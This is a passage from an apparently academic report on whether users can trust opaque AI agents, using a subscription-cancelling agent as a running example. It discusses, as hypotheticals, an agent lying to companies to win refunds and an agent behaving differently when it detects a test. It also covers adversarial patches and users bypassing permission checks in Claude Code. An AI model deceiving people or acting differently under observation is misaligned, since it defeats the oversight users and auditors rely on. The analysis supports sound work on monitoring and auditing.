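Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque tools, but objects that they treat trust and reliance as the same thing and do not discuss responsibility. For instance, a classifier has to balance false alarms against missed cases, and colleagues would normally trust a person to choose an acceptable balance. With an opaque system, there may be nobody who can take informed responsibility for that choice.

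She also gives an example of a weakness that an ordinary record would not reveal. Tom Brown and his colleagues designed a small, round, psychedelic-looking patch that anyone can print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then classify almost any picture of the scene as a toaster, and it is not entirely clear why. A classifier could have an excellent record on holiday photos and still have this flaw, because none of the photos contained the patch.

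Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with a counterexample, AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nobody can say everything it learned in training, but Ortmann thinks scientists can properly rely on it if they have convincing empirical evidence that it is reliable for the task in question, and if the researchers who tested it are trustworthy and did the tests well.

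Ortmann replies that scientists still have to trust someone, but it can be a person who has tested the system rather than one who understands it. This seems right, since one can measure how often a system is wrong without understanding why. Duede (2022) nevertheless maintains in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new, whereas Ortmann sees no new problem for social epistemology.

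Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, instead disputes that taking responsibility for something requires fully understanding it. Parents answer for a three-year-old whose brain they do not understand and whose behaviour often baffles them. Researchers answer for their own conclusions although they do not know everything that influenced their thinking. If full understanding were necessary, nobody could answer for any researcher's work, which Peters considers absurd. He proposes that people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. He also warns that Koskinen's stricter standard could excuse the companies that build opaque systems.

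This reply is persuasive about model opacity, but monitoring a system requires some way to see what it does. Parents may have to pay for a window their child broke at a neighbour's house, but if nobody tells them about it, they can do little to prevent the next one. Similarly, the provider of the subscription agent could promise to compensate users for the agent's mistakes and still be unable to make sure that it works, if the provider cannot find out whether the gym closed the account. Peters's weaker kind of responsibility therefore still requires that somebody can see the agent's actions and their results.

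### Is AlphaFold2 doubly opaque?

AlphaFold2 owes its reputation to a contest, held every two years, in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers compare each prediction with the measurement. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog sceptical of claims about AI, the organisers regarded a score of 90 on their main scale as equivalent to experimental accuracy, and AlphaFold2 was the first system to reach it. Perrakis and Sixma (2021), in *AI revolutions in biology*, call AlphaFold2's predictions of how proteins fold near-perfect, but they expect experiments to remain essential for understanding how proteins work and interact.

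On these proteins, AlphaFold2 has model opacity but hardly any action opacity. Its output is a set of positions for the parts of the protein, all of which the researcher can see. It calculates them from her own data without writing to anyone or changing anything elsewhere. She can check how well it works by comparing the predicted shape with the measured one.

The answer is less clear for most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold has predicted. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, while researchers have measured only about 300,000. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, says that researchers largely take the predictions at face value and use them for further modelling, for example in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. Until then, researchers don't know whether the particular prediction they are using is right. Still, a laboratory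 could usually try to measure the protein's structure if the prediction were important enough, and researchers can ask how closely the protein resembles others on which AlphaFold did well. Many seem cautious. Zakharova cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results.

AlphaFold2 is good evidence that testing can make up for hidden workings, but we can learn much less from it about an agent whose results nobody has checked. To build a similar record for the subscription agent, testers would have to find out from the companies what happened to each account, or set up imitation companies whose records they could read.

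### A true answer may still be luck

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a person who relies on an opaque system may lack knowledge even when the system has passed such tests and gives the right answer. In their example, a doctor uses an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. He has evidence that the system is reliable, and the prediction is true. But the system might be malfunctioning in this case, he cannot check its answer, and a mistake could be very harmful. For all he can tell, his belief could easily have been false. Schmidt and colleagues hold that knowledge is incompatible with this kind of luck, so the doctor does not know the patient's risk.

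Someone who holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers would deny that she knows this before the draw. Similarly, a high success rate makes it probable that a given prediction is right, but does not rule out that it is one of the failures.

How damaging this is depends on what the doctor needs. He has to recommend some treatment, and a well-tested prediction may be the best evidence he has. He can reasonably act on it without knowing that it is true, but not knowing should affect what he tells the patient and whether he seeks a second opinion. The subscription user is in a similar position, with less at stake. Her agent's good record may justify her decision not to call the gym herself, but it would be a poor answer if the gym later demanded three months' fees.

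One could also attribute the knowledge to a research community instead of the individual. A later version of Zakharova's preprint, *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, using an account on which such knowledge need not belong to any individual. That account suits a community that keeps testing and correcting its results much better than it suits a person alone with a one-paragraph summary.

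### Who counts the failures, and how bad are they?

Kaminski has two objections to treating a record as a measure of trustworthiness. The first is that people usually learn the record from others. Hume's ratio is attractive because anyone can work it out from experience, but few users could test an AI system on thousands of cases. Experts run these tests and publish the score, so users have to trust the experts. This does not make the score useless, but it raises the question of who vouches for the experts.

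His other objection is that a rate counts failures without considering how grave they are. An agent that almost always protects its users' data but occasionally publishes someone's medical history would still count as reliable. One can try to repair this by multiplying the failure rate by the average cost of a failure:

$$\text{expected loss per task}=p\times c$$

Suppose one agent fails in 5% of errands, at an average cost of £10 per failure, and another fails in 0.5%, at an average cost of £2,000. The second agent fails a tenth as often, but its users' expected loss is 20 times as high, at £10 per errand rather than 50p.

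Kaminski anticipates this kind of repair and replies that it goes beyond reliability, because someone has to decide how bad a breach of privacy or an unjust decision is. He is right that counting successes cannot show how bad a failure is. But insurers and doctors regularly judge how bad an outcome is, and they still need to know how often things go wrong. The objection is a reason to use other information alongside the failure rate, but only a weak reason to ignore that rate.

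Humphreys makes a more radical version of the objection, which Durán (2025) describes and tries to answer in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Police might use face-recognition software with an outstanding record to place suspects at crime scenes. If it then identifies an innocent person, that one error barely changes its success rate. Humphreys argues that the error can still be serious enough for people to stop regarding the software as reliable. He calls such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

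Durán replies that these errors happen when some of the evidence for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of his examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after about 37 seconds. Its guidance software tried to store a value for the rocket's horizontal velocity that was too large for the format, which could hold nothing above 32,767. The engineers had reused this part of the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, without adequately checking whether it suited the new rocket's different flight path. A formal check could have found the fault in advance, so an engineer who looked only at the software's successful flights would have overlooked an important kind of evidence.

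This answer works well for Ariane 5 because investigators could trace the explosion to a particular line of reasoning that nobody had checked. With an opaque model, investigators may be unable to tell which check was missing, as with the toaster patch. A false refund claim, unlike a rocket explosion, may not even prompt an investigation.

### What a spotless record shows

Suppose that the user has given the agent 300 errands and has never noticed a failure. How reassuring this should be depends on the detection rate d, the share of failures that she notices. If the failure rate is p, the chance of noticing nothing in N errands is

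$$(1-pd)^N$$

Statisticians often ask how large p could be before such a spotless record became very unlikely, with a chance of less than 5%. This value is called the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/N}}{d}\approx\frac{3}{N\,d}$$

With 300 errands and a detection rate of 100%, the approximation gives a bound of 3/300, or 1%. If she notices only one failure in ten, the bound rises to 10%.

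| Record without a noticed failure | Share of failures noticed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 errands | All | About 1% |
| 300 errands | 1 in 10 | About 10% |
| 300 errands | 1 in 50 | About 50% |
| 60 errands, chosen at random and fully inspected | All | About 5% |

If the true rate were higher than the bound, the user would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, because that chance also depends on what she had reason to expect beforehand.

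Someone who doesn't know the detection rate can choose 60 finished errands at random and find out exactly what happened in each, as in the last row of the table. If all 60 succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. If one failed, the bound is just under 8%. Without this inspection, getting the 5% bound at a detection rate of one in ten would take 600 errands with no noticed failure.

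The choice of which cases to inspect has to be random because people tend to pick unusual ones. Inspecting only suspicious-looking summaries would probably make the agent seem worse than it is, and inspecting only short, simple errands would make it seem better.

Few users could check 60 errands alone. If reading the log of one errand takes an hour and a half, reading 60 takes 90 hours, and the user would still have to contact the companies. An auditor could draw the sample from many users' errands and share the result with all of them. The bound on the failure rate would then apply to the average errand in that pool, but someone whose contracts are in three languages might have a much higher failure rate than the average user.

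Random inspection also tends to miss the rare disasters that concern Kaminski. If an agent does something terrible in one errand out of 1,000, a sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including a case. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 inspections without a failure. Testing directly for a particular disaster may be more efficient, for example by giving the agent an errand in which only a lie would get the refund.

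Even for common failures, the calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every failure in her sample and that the model stays the same. If she recognises only 80% of the failures, the bound rises from about 5% to about 6%. If she reads only the agent's log, she may miss every case where the gym failed to act on a cancellation. After an update that nobody can explain, the old sample is weak evidence about the new version. If the provider released such an update every month, an auditor would need 720 inspections a year to keep the bound at 5%.

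Finally, the system must behave the same way whether or not anyone will inspect its work. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. The cars passed but polluted far more on the road. An AI agent might also behave differently if it sees signs that it is being tested, such as an imitation gym with no other customers, even if no one designed it to. An inspector can reduce this risk by waiting until real errands are finished and then picking some at random to check, provided that the agent cannot edit the log in the meantime.

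## Can the system itself be trusted?

The subscription user might say that she trusts her agent, as drivers say they trust their satnav. Baier would have replied that the user only relies on it. If so, the user need only ask how well the agent works, not whether it deserves her trust. But if Baier was wrong, the user may be able to trust the system itself as well as the people behind it.

### Betrayal or a bad forecast

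A woman waiting for a friend to drive her to the airport can expect that he will come, in the way an astronomer expects a star to rise. She can also expect it *of* him. If he stays in bed, her forecast was wrong in both cases, but only in the second has he let her down. The philosopher Paul Faulkner drew this distinction, and Kaminski, in his chapter of the volume by Bücker and colleagues, combines it with work by Richard Moran and Bernd Lahno into a case against trust in technology:

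1. Someone who trusts expects something of another, so a breach of trust is a betrayal as well as a surprise (Faulkner).
2. Only someone who freely took on a responsibility can betray it (Moran).
3. Treating a person's behaviour as the output of a mechanism means no longer treating them as a free agent (Lahno).
4. A technical system is a mechanism, and cannot recognise or accept a responsibility.
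5. Therefore, trust in a technical system is a category mistake, like the idea of a heavy number.

Surveillance and threats also suggest that trust is not a kind of prediction. Reading the friend's diary, following him around and threatening him with penalties would all make his behaviour easier to predict, but most people would say that someone who does these things does not trust him.

The same test gives a different result for an AI agent. If the argument is right, a user who reads every line of the agent's log wrongs nobody. The people who avoided reading their AI companions' letters out of respect for the companions' privacy were showing software a courtesy they owe only to persons. A user who accepts action opacity for that reason gives up evidence for no benefit.

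Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing AI with three accounts of trust. AI meets the "rational" account, but Ryan considers this a form of reliance. It does not meet the affective and normative accounts, which require emotions or the capacity to be responsible for one's actions. Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If the subscription agent makes a false refund claim, for example, saying "the agent betrayed me" doesn't identify anyone who could put it right. According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, many writers on medical AI similarly object that talk of trust lends itself to "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language for show.

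The argument depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". She counted firms and government bodies as agents. Kaminski replies that the word "autonomous" is ambiguous. A system is technically autonomous if it follows rules that its developers did not write directly, whereas a person is morally autonomous because she can recognise an obligation and accept it. An AI agent that chooses which web pages to open is autonomous only in the technical sense. Kaminski assumes that no technical system is morally autonomous but does not try to prove it, and the argument depends on that assumption.

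Even if the argument succeeds, it does not help the user much. Its conclusion is that she should rely on the agent instead of trusting it, but to rely on it sensibly she needs evidence that it works, and double opacity hides most of that evidence from her.

### Does trust need transparency?

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust. Good results alone may not be enough. Suppose two agents review a user's statements and cancel the same four subscriptions, one because she had stopped using them and the other because their names come late in the alphabet. The agents did equally well this year, but she has reason to trust only the first with next year's statements, and she can't tell which agent that is without knowing how they decided.

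Von Eschenbach thinks models with understandable decision processes are promising but so far do little to make AI less opaque to most observers. He therefore recommends making the whole socio-technical system around AI more trustworthy, including the people and institutions as well as the software.

Wood (2026) objects directly in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people trust each other without seeing into one another's minds. Similarly, a dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist does, even though the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. An explanation also cannot replace trust, because the user has to trust the explanation. Wood suggests that a system that explains everything and is sometimes wrong could lose more trust than one that never explains itself.

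Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. A weapon that hits enemy vehicles every time may ignore nearby civilians, while one designed for restraint may strike less often. The agent that wins the most refunds may be the one that lies most readily. Wood argues that testing could show that an opaque system is capable and reliable, and even ethical if it always held back in doubtful cases. He is less sure that an AI system could be sincere.

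This is a good answer to model opacity, but in all of his examples somebody can see what the system does. The owner sees how the dog behaves, and the testers see where the weapon strikes. The subscription user can see that a refund arrived, which is evidence that the agent is capable, but she hasn't read the messages that would show whether it acted ethically.

Wood's examples therefore count against a strict requirement that users understand a system's workings. A weaker requirement, that they can see either its workings or its actions, is more plausible, but the user's agent does not meet that one either, because both are hidden.

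### Trust without questions

After Baier, many philosophers replaced her emphasis on good will with other conditions, such as a commitment by the trusted person, but still assumed that only agents could be trusted. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, rejects this assumption. A climber who trusts her rope puts her weight on it and stops asking whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground because he has nowhere else to step, but he tests each foothold and does not trust it. On a normal path, he trusts the ground and thinks about other things. For Nguyen, trust in this sense is a general disposition not to question something. It comes in degrees, and a moment of doubt does not end it.

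This account also explains why people can feel betrayed by an object. People let the things they trust into their thinking and acting. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists as if she had remembered them herself. If it fails, she may feel much as she would if her memory failed or her hands began to shake. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) calls such openings into the mind "enormously efficient – and dangerous".

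Nguyen denies that trust in an object is always trust in its maker. A climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, and she can't learn this from the manufacturer's good intentions. Nguyen does not think ropes deserve moral blame, and he presents this kind of trust as one among several.

Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude fits AI agents well, because a user might give an agent her bank statements so that she can stop thinking about her subscriptions. It also avoids most of the argument that trusting an AI is a category mistake, since it doesn't require the agent to accept a responsibility. But the account mainly describes what trust is, and because people can take an unquestioning attitude even towards a rotten bridge, it does little to show whether a system deserves trust.

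*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") accepts that people can trust AI systems in Nguyen's sense, but argues that they should never do so blindly. They also need epistemic vigilance, a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. This does not involve actively searching for such signs, which the paper considers incompatible with trust. For example, a pedestrian need not test every paving stone, but should slow down if one wobbles.

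This runs into the same difficulty as the alertness that some defenders of believing by default require, because action opacity keeps many signs from the user. One can make this precise by dividing the detection rate d, the share of failures that she notices, into two factors:

$$d=s\times v$$

Here s is the share of failures that produce a sign she could notice, and v is the share of those signs she notices. Vigilance can raise v, but even when v is 1, d cannot exceed s. If only one in five failures produces such a sign, she will miss the other four however alert she is.

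Model opacity also means that she may not know what a sign of failure looks like. A human assistant who had misread the bank statements would probably write a muddled summary, but an agent can make the same mistake and write a clear one. *Trustworthy AI* calls machine-learning mistakes that are unlike human ones "strange errors", and argues that a model's reliability therefore does not carry the same weight as a human expert's. The cues people have learned from dealing with each other may be of little use in spotting such errors.

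The obvious remedy is to look for failures, which *Caveat Usor* rules out. Nguyen's account is more flexible because it treats trust as a general disposition, which can survive an occasional check. A user who inspects one randomly chosen errand a month could leave the others unquestioned and still trust the agent to a considerable degree. Nguyen's view seems better, because a ban on searching would make trust least safe with systems that show the fewest signs of failure.

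### Do people stay alert?

Much of the evidence about people's vigilance towards agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default, it used to ask for permission before taking many kinds of action. The Decoder reports that, in a study Anthropic published in early 2026, new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

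Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are doing roughly what *Caveat Usor* recommends. But the interruption rate does not show whether they step in at the right moments or how many mistakes they miss. They also have longer stretches of work to follow. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that the agent's longest periods of work without stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

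Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This does not prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

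Anthropic got stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

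If the subscription user were as vigilant as the average tester, and one in five failures produced a visible sign, she would notice fewer than 3% of failures:

$$d=0.2\times0.136\approx0.027$$

This is only an illustration. The testers judged commands before they ran rather than looking for signs of failure afterwards, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Still, many real users had reduced or removed the checks on their own computers. By June 2026, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed.

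Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the experiment and did not get worse over a long session. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it would still have let through 11%. A user who relies on the check no longer has to stay alert, but she depends on two AI systems instead of one.

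The experiment also suggests that revealing more of an agent's actions may not be enough. The dangerous command was on the screen, so action opacity cannot explain why so many testers approved it. Showing users every action would increase s, but the extra messages might reduce v, and the detection rate could fall. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* adds that people supervising a system may be unable to follow every step or act in time, as in high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough.

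### Users as handlers

Wood suggests that people who work with opaque systems in medicine or war should stop thinking of themselves as users and become handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. This broader proposal is also based on the idea that operators can get to know an opaque system as a handler knows her dog.

A handler would get to know the system while its developers were still training it. She would see the data and the system's mistakes, and try to trick it or make it fail. In the field, she would decide when it was safe to let it act, and would be responsible for the outcome. Afterwards, she would help find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

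Wood uses the example of two Labradors, both told to fetch the same object, to show why it is useful to know how a system was trained. The dog trained to hunt runs straight for the object, while the dog trained as a guide first makes sure the person it looks after is safe. Someone who knew only that both dogs could fetch would not expect this difference.

The proposal addresses the problem of not knowing which signs matter, but Wood offers no experiment to show that handlers would catch more errors. He acknowledges that familiarity does not always make behaviour easier to predict, and that pet owners are not always better at predicting it than people with technical knowledge. He thinks explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, or could give her a false sense of security. In his view, only research on real teams can settle the question.

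Familiarity can also make people too attached to a machine. Wood mentions a soldier who had tears in his eyes when he asked a repair shop to fix his bomb-disposal robot, "Scooby-Doo". Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Such attachment could make a handler slower to suspect a fault. A fault in an AI system may also affect many machines at once, whereas a frightened dog usually causes problems only where it is.

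Wood warns that buying a trained dog does not make someone its handler, and an ordinary customer of an AI agent is in much the same position as the dog's buyer. The subscription user gets an agent that is already trained, and the provider may change it next month. She could still test it by giving it bank statements from a year she has already reviewed herself and asking which subscriptions it would cancel. If it wrongly picked those that never send emails, she would know to check such subscriptions next time. This test would not show her what the agent writes to companies on a real errand.

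Nor could she reasonably take on a handler's responsibility, since she can neither watch the agent during an errand nor call it back.

### Healthy food and healthy bodies

Kaminski accepts the category-mistake argument but thinks there is another meaningful way to speak of trusting technology. He compares it to the way people call a set of rules just, although rules have no character and cannot care about anyone. In his view, they mean both that the rules reliably produce just decisions and that the rules came from deliberation guided by justice, for example about how to share resources fairly.

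Aristotle observed that some words have a central meaning to which their other meanings refer, a structure known as *pros hen* ("in relation to one"). "Healthy" primarily describes a body. Food is called healthy because it promotes a body's health, not because the food itself is in good health. Similarly, "trustworthy" primarily describes a person's character. According to Kaminski, it can also describe a system whose developers set out to make it trustworthy.

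Kaminski considers it too simple to say that the system is merely reliable and only its developers are trustworthy, because the system, not its developers, makes each decision and stops each attempt to steal data, and people trust it to do so.

Kaminski also argues that trustworthiness is the unity of whichever virtues matter in the situation, rather than one requirement alongside others such as privacy and fairness. When people explain why they lost trust in someone, they say that the person was dishonest or lacked the courage to stand up for them. A trustworthy subscription agent would have to judge accurately what its user needs, keep her statements private and be honest with the companies it writes to.

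This account explains why people who have been betrayed often ask both how they could have been so wrong about someone and how that person could have deceived them. The second question would make no sense if trust were only a prediction, and purely moral theories have trouble explaining the first. With an AI system, users could reasonably put the second question to its developers.

There are good reasons to doubt how much this account supports trust in present systems. People who write rules can consider each one, whereas a learned model, as Kaminski himself notes, is the result of training. Developers who sincerely want an honest agent may still train it on ratings that reward it for looking successful.

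Kaminski says that just rules must reliably produce just decisions, so a trustworthy system presumably needs to behave well in addition to having good intentions. People can find out whether a food is healthy by studying those who eat it, but the subscription user can't easily check her agent in a similar way, because she cannot see most of what it does to her accounts or in her name.

It is also hard to tell virtue from a convincing imitation. Kaminski describes a colleague who is friendly only while the boss is present. Other colleagues notice how quickly his friendliness disappears when she leaves, but she never sees this. The subscription user is in the boss's position, because she sees little beyond what the agent shows her.

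Familiarity with a technology usually helps people judge it, but Kaminski thinks opaque models, rapid development and massive marketing make this much harder with AI. Often there is no neutral way to define a fair decision by a model. He concludes that finding out whether a system has the relevant virtues "overwhelms individual users", and that institutions, the media and communities have to do it together.

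## Trusting those who vouch for the system

A user who cannot judge an AI agent herself may know of someone who can, such as an auditor, a consumer organisation or a magazine that tests software. She would then depend on their judgment, much as the buyer of a used car depends on a mechanic's. This is reasonable only if she has grounds for trusting them and they can see things about the agent that she cannot.

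### Users as laypeople

A patient who accepts a diagnosis usually cannot follow all the reasoning behind it without years of medical training. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that users of opaque AI are in a similar position, and that people should therefore judge these systems by the standards they apply to experts instead of expecting an explanation that anyone could follow. In Ross's view, users want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and there may be other ways to establish that.

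According to Hardwig, whose account Ross adopts, a layperson can reasonably defer to an expert if she has not investigated the question herself, is unable to do so, and could not assess the expert's evidence. Ross turns these points into conditions for using an opaque model on tasks that could seriously affect people's welfare:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale planned for the opaque model.
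- No transparent model could do it in practice.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time that the task allows.

The last condition requires a real inability to explain the model, so a company that could explain it but prefers not to spend the money fails the condition. Ross is writing about models, but if we extend the condition to actions, the subscription agent fails it whenever the provider has a log it could show the user. The comparison with experts may therefore excuse the agent's model opacity, but it does not excuse action opacity that the provider could reduce.

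Ross thinks patients can trust a doctor without believing she is a good person, because institutions train and license doctors and can take the licence away. AI has the beginnings of such a system in the standards of bodies like the International Organization for Standardization. But Ross concedes that the institutions that certify human experts have proved themselves over a long time, while AI's history is short and chequered. One tentative suggestion is to measure a model's experience in epochs, or passes through its training data, instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because a doctor's years in practice include treating patients who then recovered or did not, while an epoch only takes the model through the same data again.

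Licensing also depends on people noticing bad work. A medical board can strike off a surgeon because patients and colleagues complain. A user who never learns that her agent made a false refund claim can't report it, so a licensing body for agents would have to look for failures itself.

### Choosing between experts

Suppose that one auditor certifies the subscription agent and another warns against it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts is more credible. He discusses five kinds of evidence:

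- *The experts' arguments.* The user may not understand the technical points, but she can notice if one auditor answers every objection and the other changes the subject.
- *The agreement of other experts.* She can find out whether most other auditors side with the first or the second.
- *Appraisals by people who assess experts.* These include degrees, licences and professional reviews.
- *Interests and biases.* She has less reason to believe an auditor whose largest client is the provider.
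- *Track records.* She can look at how earlier judgments turned out.

Goldman explains track records with the example of an eclipse. A layperson cannot check an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. Some verdicts on AI agents can be checked in the same way. An auditor who warned that an agent would leak data gains credibility when the leak is reported in the news. But if she wrongly certified that an agent makes no false refund claims, her mistake might never be discovered. Action opacity can therefore hide the auditor's failures as well as the agent's.

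The agreement of other experts can also mislead, because some of them may be repeating what others say. Let H be the claim that the agent is safe, and suppose that auditors X and Y both approve it. The odds of H are then

$$\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

where X and Y stand for the two approvals. Suppose that each auditor approves 80% of safe agents and 20% of unsafe ones, and that the user starts with even odds. After X's approval, the odds are 4 to 1, so she should be 80% confident that the agent is safe. If Y has tested the agent independently, the last fraction is also 4, and her confidence rises to 94%. If Y always copies X, the last fraction is 1 and Y's approval adds nothing. If Y copies X half the time, the fraction is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and her confidence rises to 86%.

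Goldman concludes that a follower who would agree with a leader whether or not the leader is right adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not always true. One exception is a follower who chooses her leader carefully. If Y would never copy a careless auditor, the fact that she copies X is evidence that X is careful, even though Y has not tested the agent herself.

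Experts' judgments can also be dependent on each other without anyone copying. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the major credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from American mortgages. Their agreement was weak evidence that the securities were safe, because the agencies took payment from the issuers and made similar assumptions about house prices. Ross suggests that several opaque models could confirm each other's answers if they have different designs and training data. Ten models that learned from much the same web pages, however, may provide little more evidence than one.

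*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that laypeople should not try to settle a technical dispute themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give them a better-justified judgment. When auditors disagree, the most sensible response may be to suspend judgment and deny the agent access to one's email.

### The circle of trust

Kaminski considers the advice to "simply listen to experts" too simple, because experts disagree, some are careless, and some commit scientific misconduct. Very few people have the knowledge and resources to avoid these problems by evaluating the system themselves.

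He adds a more basic difficulty, taken from Bernd Lahno, that what people accept as evidence already depends on whether they trust its source. Goldman's five kinds of evidence show how hard this is to avoid. To find out who pays an auditor, the user might read a newspaper. If she distrusts the newspaper, an article that persuades her friend will not persuade her, and she'll need another source to judge whether her distrust is fair.

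Kaminski concludes that people cannot escape this circle and have to deal with it. He thinks it is less of a problem if they move in trustworthy networks. He compares this to the difficulty of distinguishing science from pseudoscience. Those who look for a foundation want one criterion or body of evidence that needs no further support, whereas coherentists ask how well many claims and methods support each other. But Kaminski notes that assessing this coherence also requires trust.

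He is probably right that no user can start from evidence that requires no trust at all. But claims can easily be coherent without being true. Members of a sect agree with each other, and so do companies that certify each other's products. Advising users to rely on trustworthy networks helps only if they have some way to recognise such a network.

A network that vouches for a system can discover its own mistakes by checking evidence that neither the system nor its maker controls. The official tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars agreed with each other for years because they all measured exhaust in the laboratory conditions that the software recognised. Researchers at West Virginia University got very different results when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. An auditor could check the subscription agent in a similar way, by asking the gym for its records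 instead of relying on the agent's log.

A network is also more likely to discover its mistakes if someone in it, such as a rival company or a journalist, would benefit from exposing them. Its history is also evidence of how carefully its members check. For example, a certifier that has examined hundreds of agents and never refused or withdrawn a certificate probably hasn't examined them thoroughly.

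The user will usually learn about these signs from other people, so she still has to trust someone else's word. But finding out whether a certifier has ever refused a certificate takes much less expertise than evaluating a language model. Some signs are also harder to fake than others. Refusing a large client is stronger evidence than the word "independent" on a website, which anyone can put there, because the refusal loses the certifier money.

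The institutions that vouch for a system can also be hard to understand. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* (2023) calls an institution opaque if its users cannot see or assess how it makes decisions, and gives healthcare and legal systems as examples. An institution may be clear to its staff but baffling to patients or defendants. People who cannot see its reasons may suspect that those reasons would not withstand scrutiny. A guide could help them, but finding one takes effort, and they would have to trust the guide.

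According to the same essay, people rarely want to watch an institution all the time, but they want to be able to look when something puzzles or disappoints them. Auditors could realistically meet this demand by publishing their methods and answering questions about disputed verdicts, without explaining every test to everyone.

### Who is able to judge?

Many guidelines on trustworthy AI list properties such as fairness, reliability and privacy. In the opening chapter of Bücker and colleagues' volume, Kaminski, Marcus Düwell and Philipp Richter first ask whether anyone can tell if a system has these properties. Their "capacity approach" holds that reasonable trust requires the capacity to evaluate the system. Whoever evaluates it must understand, at least in principle, how it works and how it relates to the values at stake.

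The chapter uses Kaminski's pairing of model opacity and pragmatic opacity, but it defines pragmatic opacity more broadly than action opacity is defined in this report. Pragmatic opacity includes the quality of a system's results, its side effects, and its long-term social and political consequences.

Both kinds of opacity can hinder explanation and understanding, which the chapter distinguishes with the example of credit scoring. Someone can explain a rejected loan application if she can identify the factors that led to the rejection. To understand the model, she must also be able to predict what it would have done in other circumstances, for instance if the applicant had two children instead of three, or lived in Bonn instead of Gelsenkirchen. The same distinction applies to the model's effects on society. Someone might be able to explain why fewer older people have applied for loans since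 the bank introduced the system, but to understand its social effects, she would also have to be able to predict, for example, how a different weighting of the factors would affect small businesses. A computer scientist might understand the model very well without understanding its effects on those businesses.

Not everyone needs all these capacities. The introduction to the volume gives the example of a city that writes to its citizens about an election. The city assumes that they can read, find out about the parties and get to the polling station, but not that they could organise the count, which is the job of the electoral authorities. Kaminski, Düwell and Richter think that AI requires a similar division of labour, but doubt that one central institution could keep up with all the new systems. They recommend connecting individuals and organisations through channels of communication and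 spaces for reflection.

Evaluation also has preconditions, which the chapter takes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. "Option values" preserve people's ability to choose between alternatives. If one program has become the industry standard, a customer may rightly conclude that it is bad and still have to use it. "Legacy values" preserve people's ability to direct their own lives by their own standards. To do that, they need to know when a system affects them. For example, someone whose credit score depends on her browsing history cannot object if she does not know that anyone is recording it.

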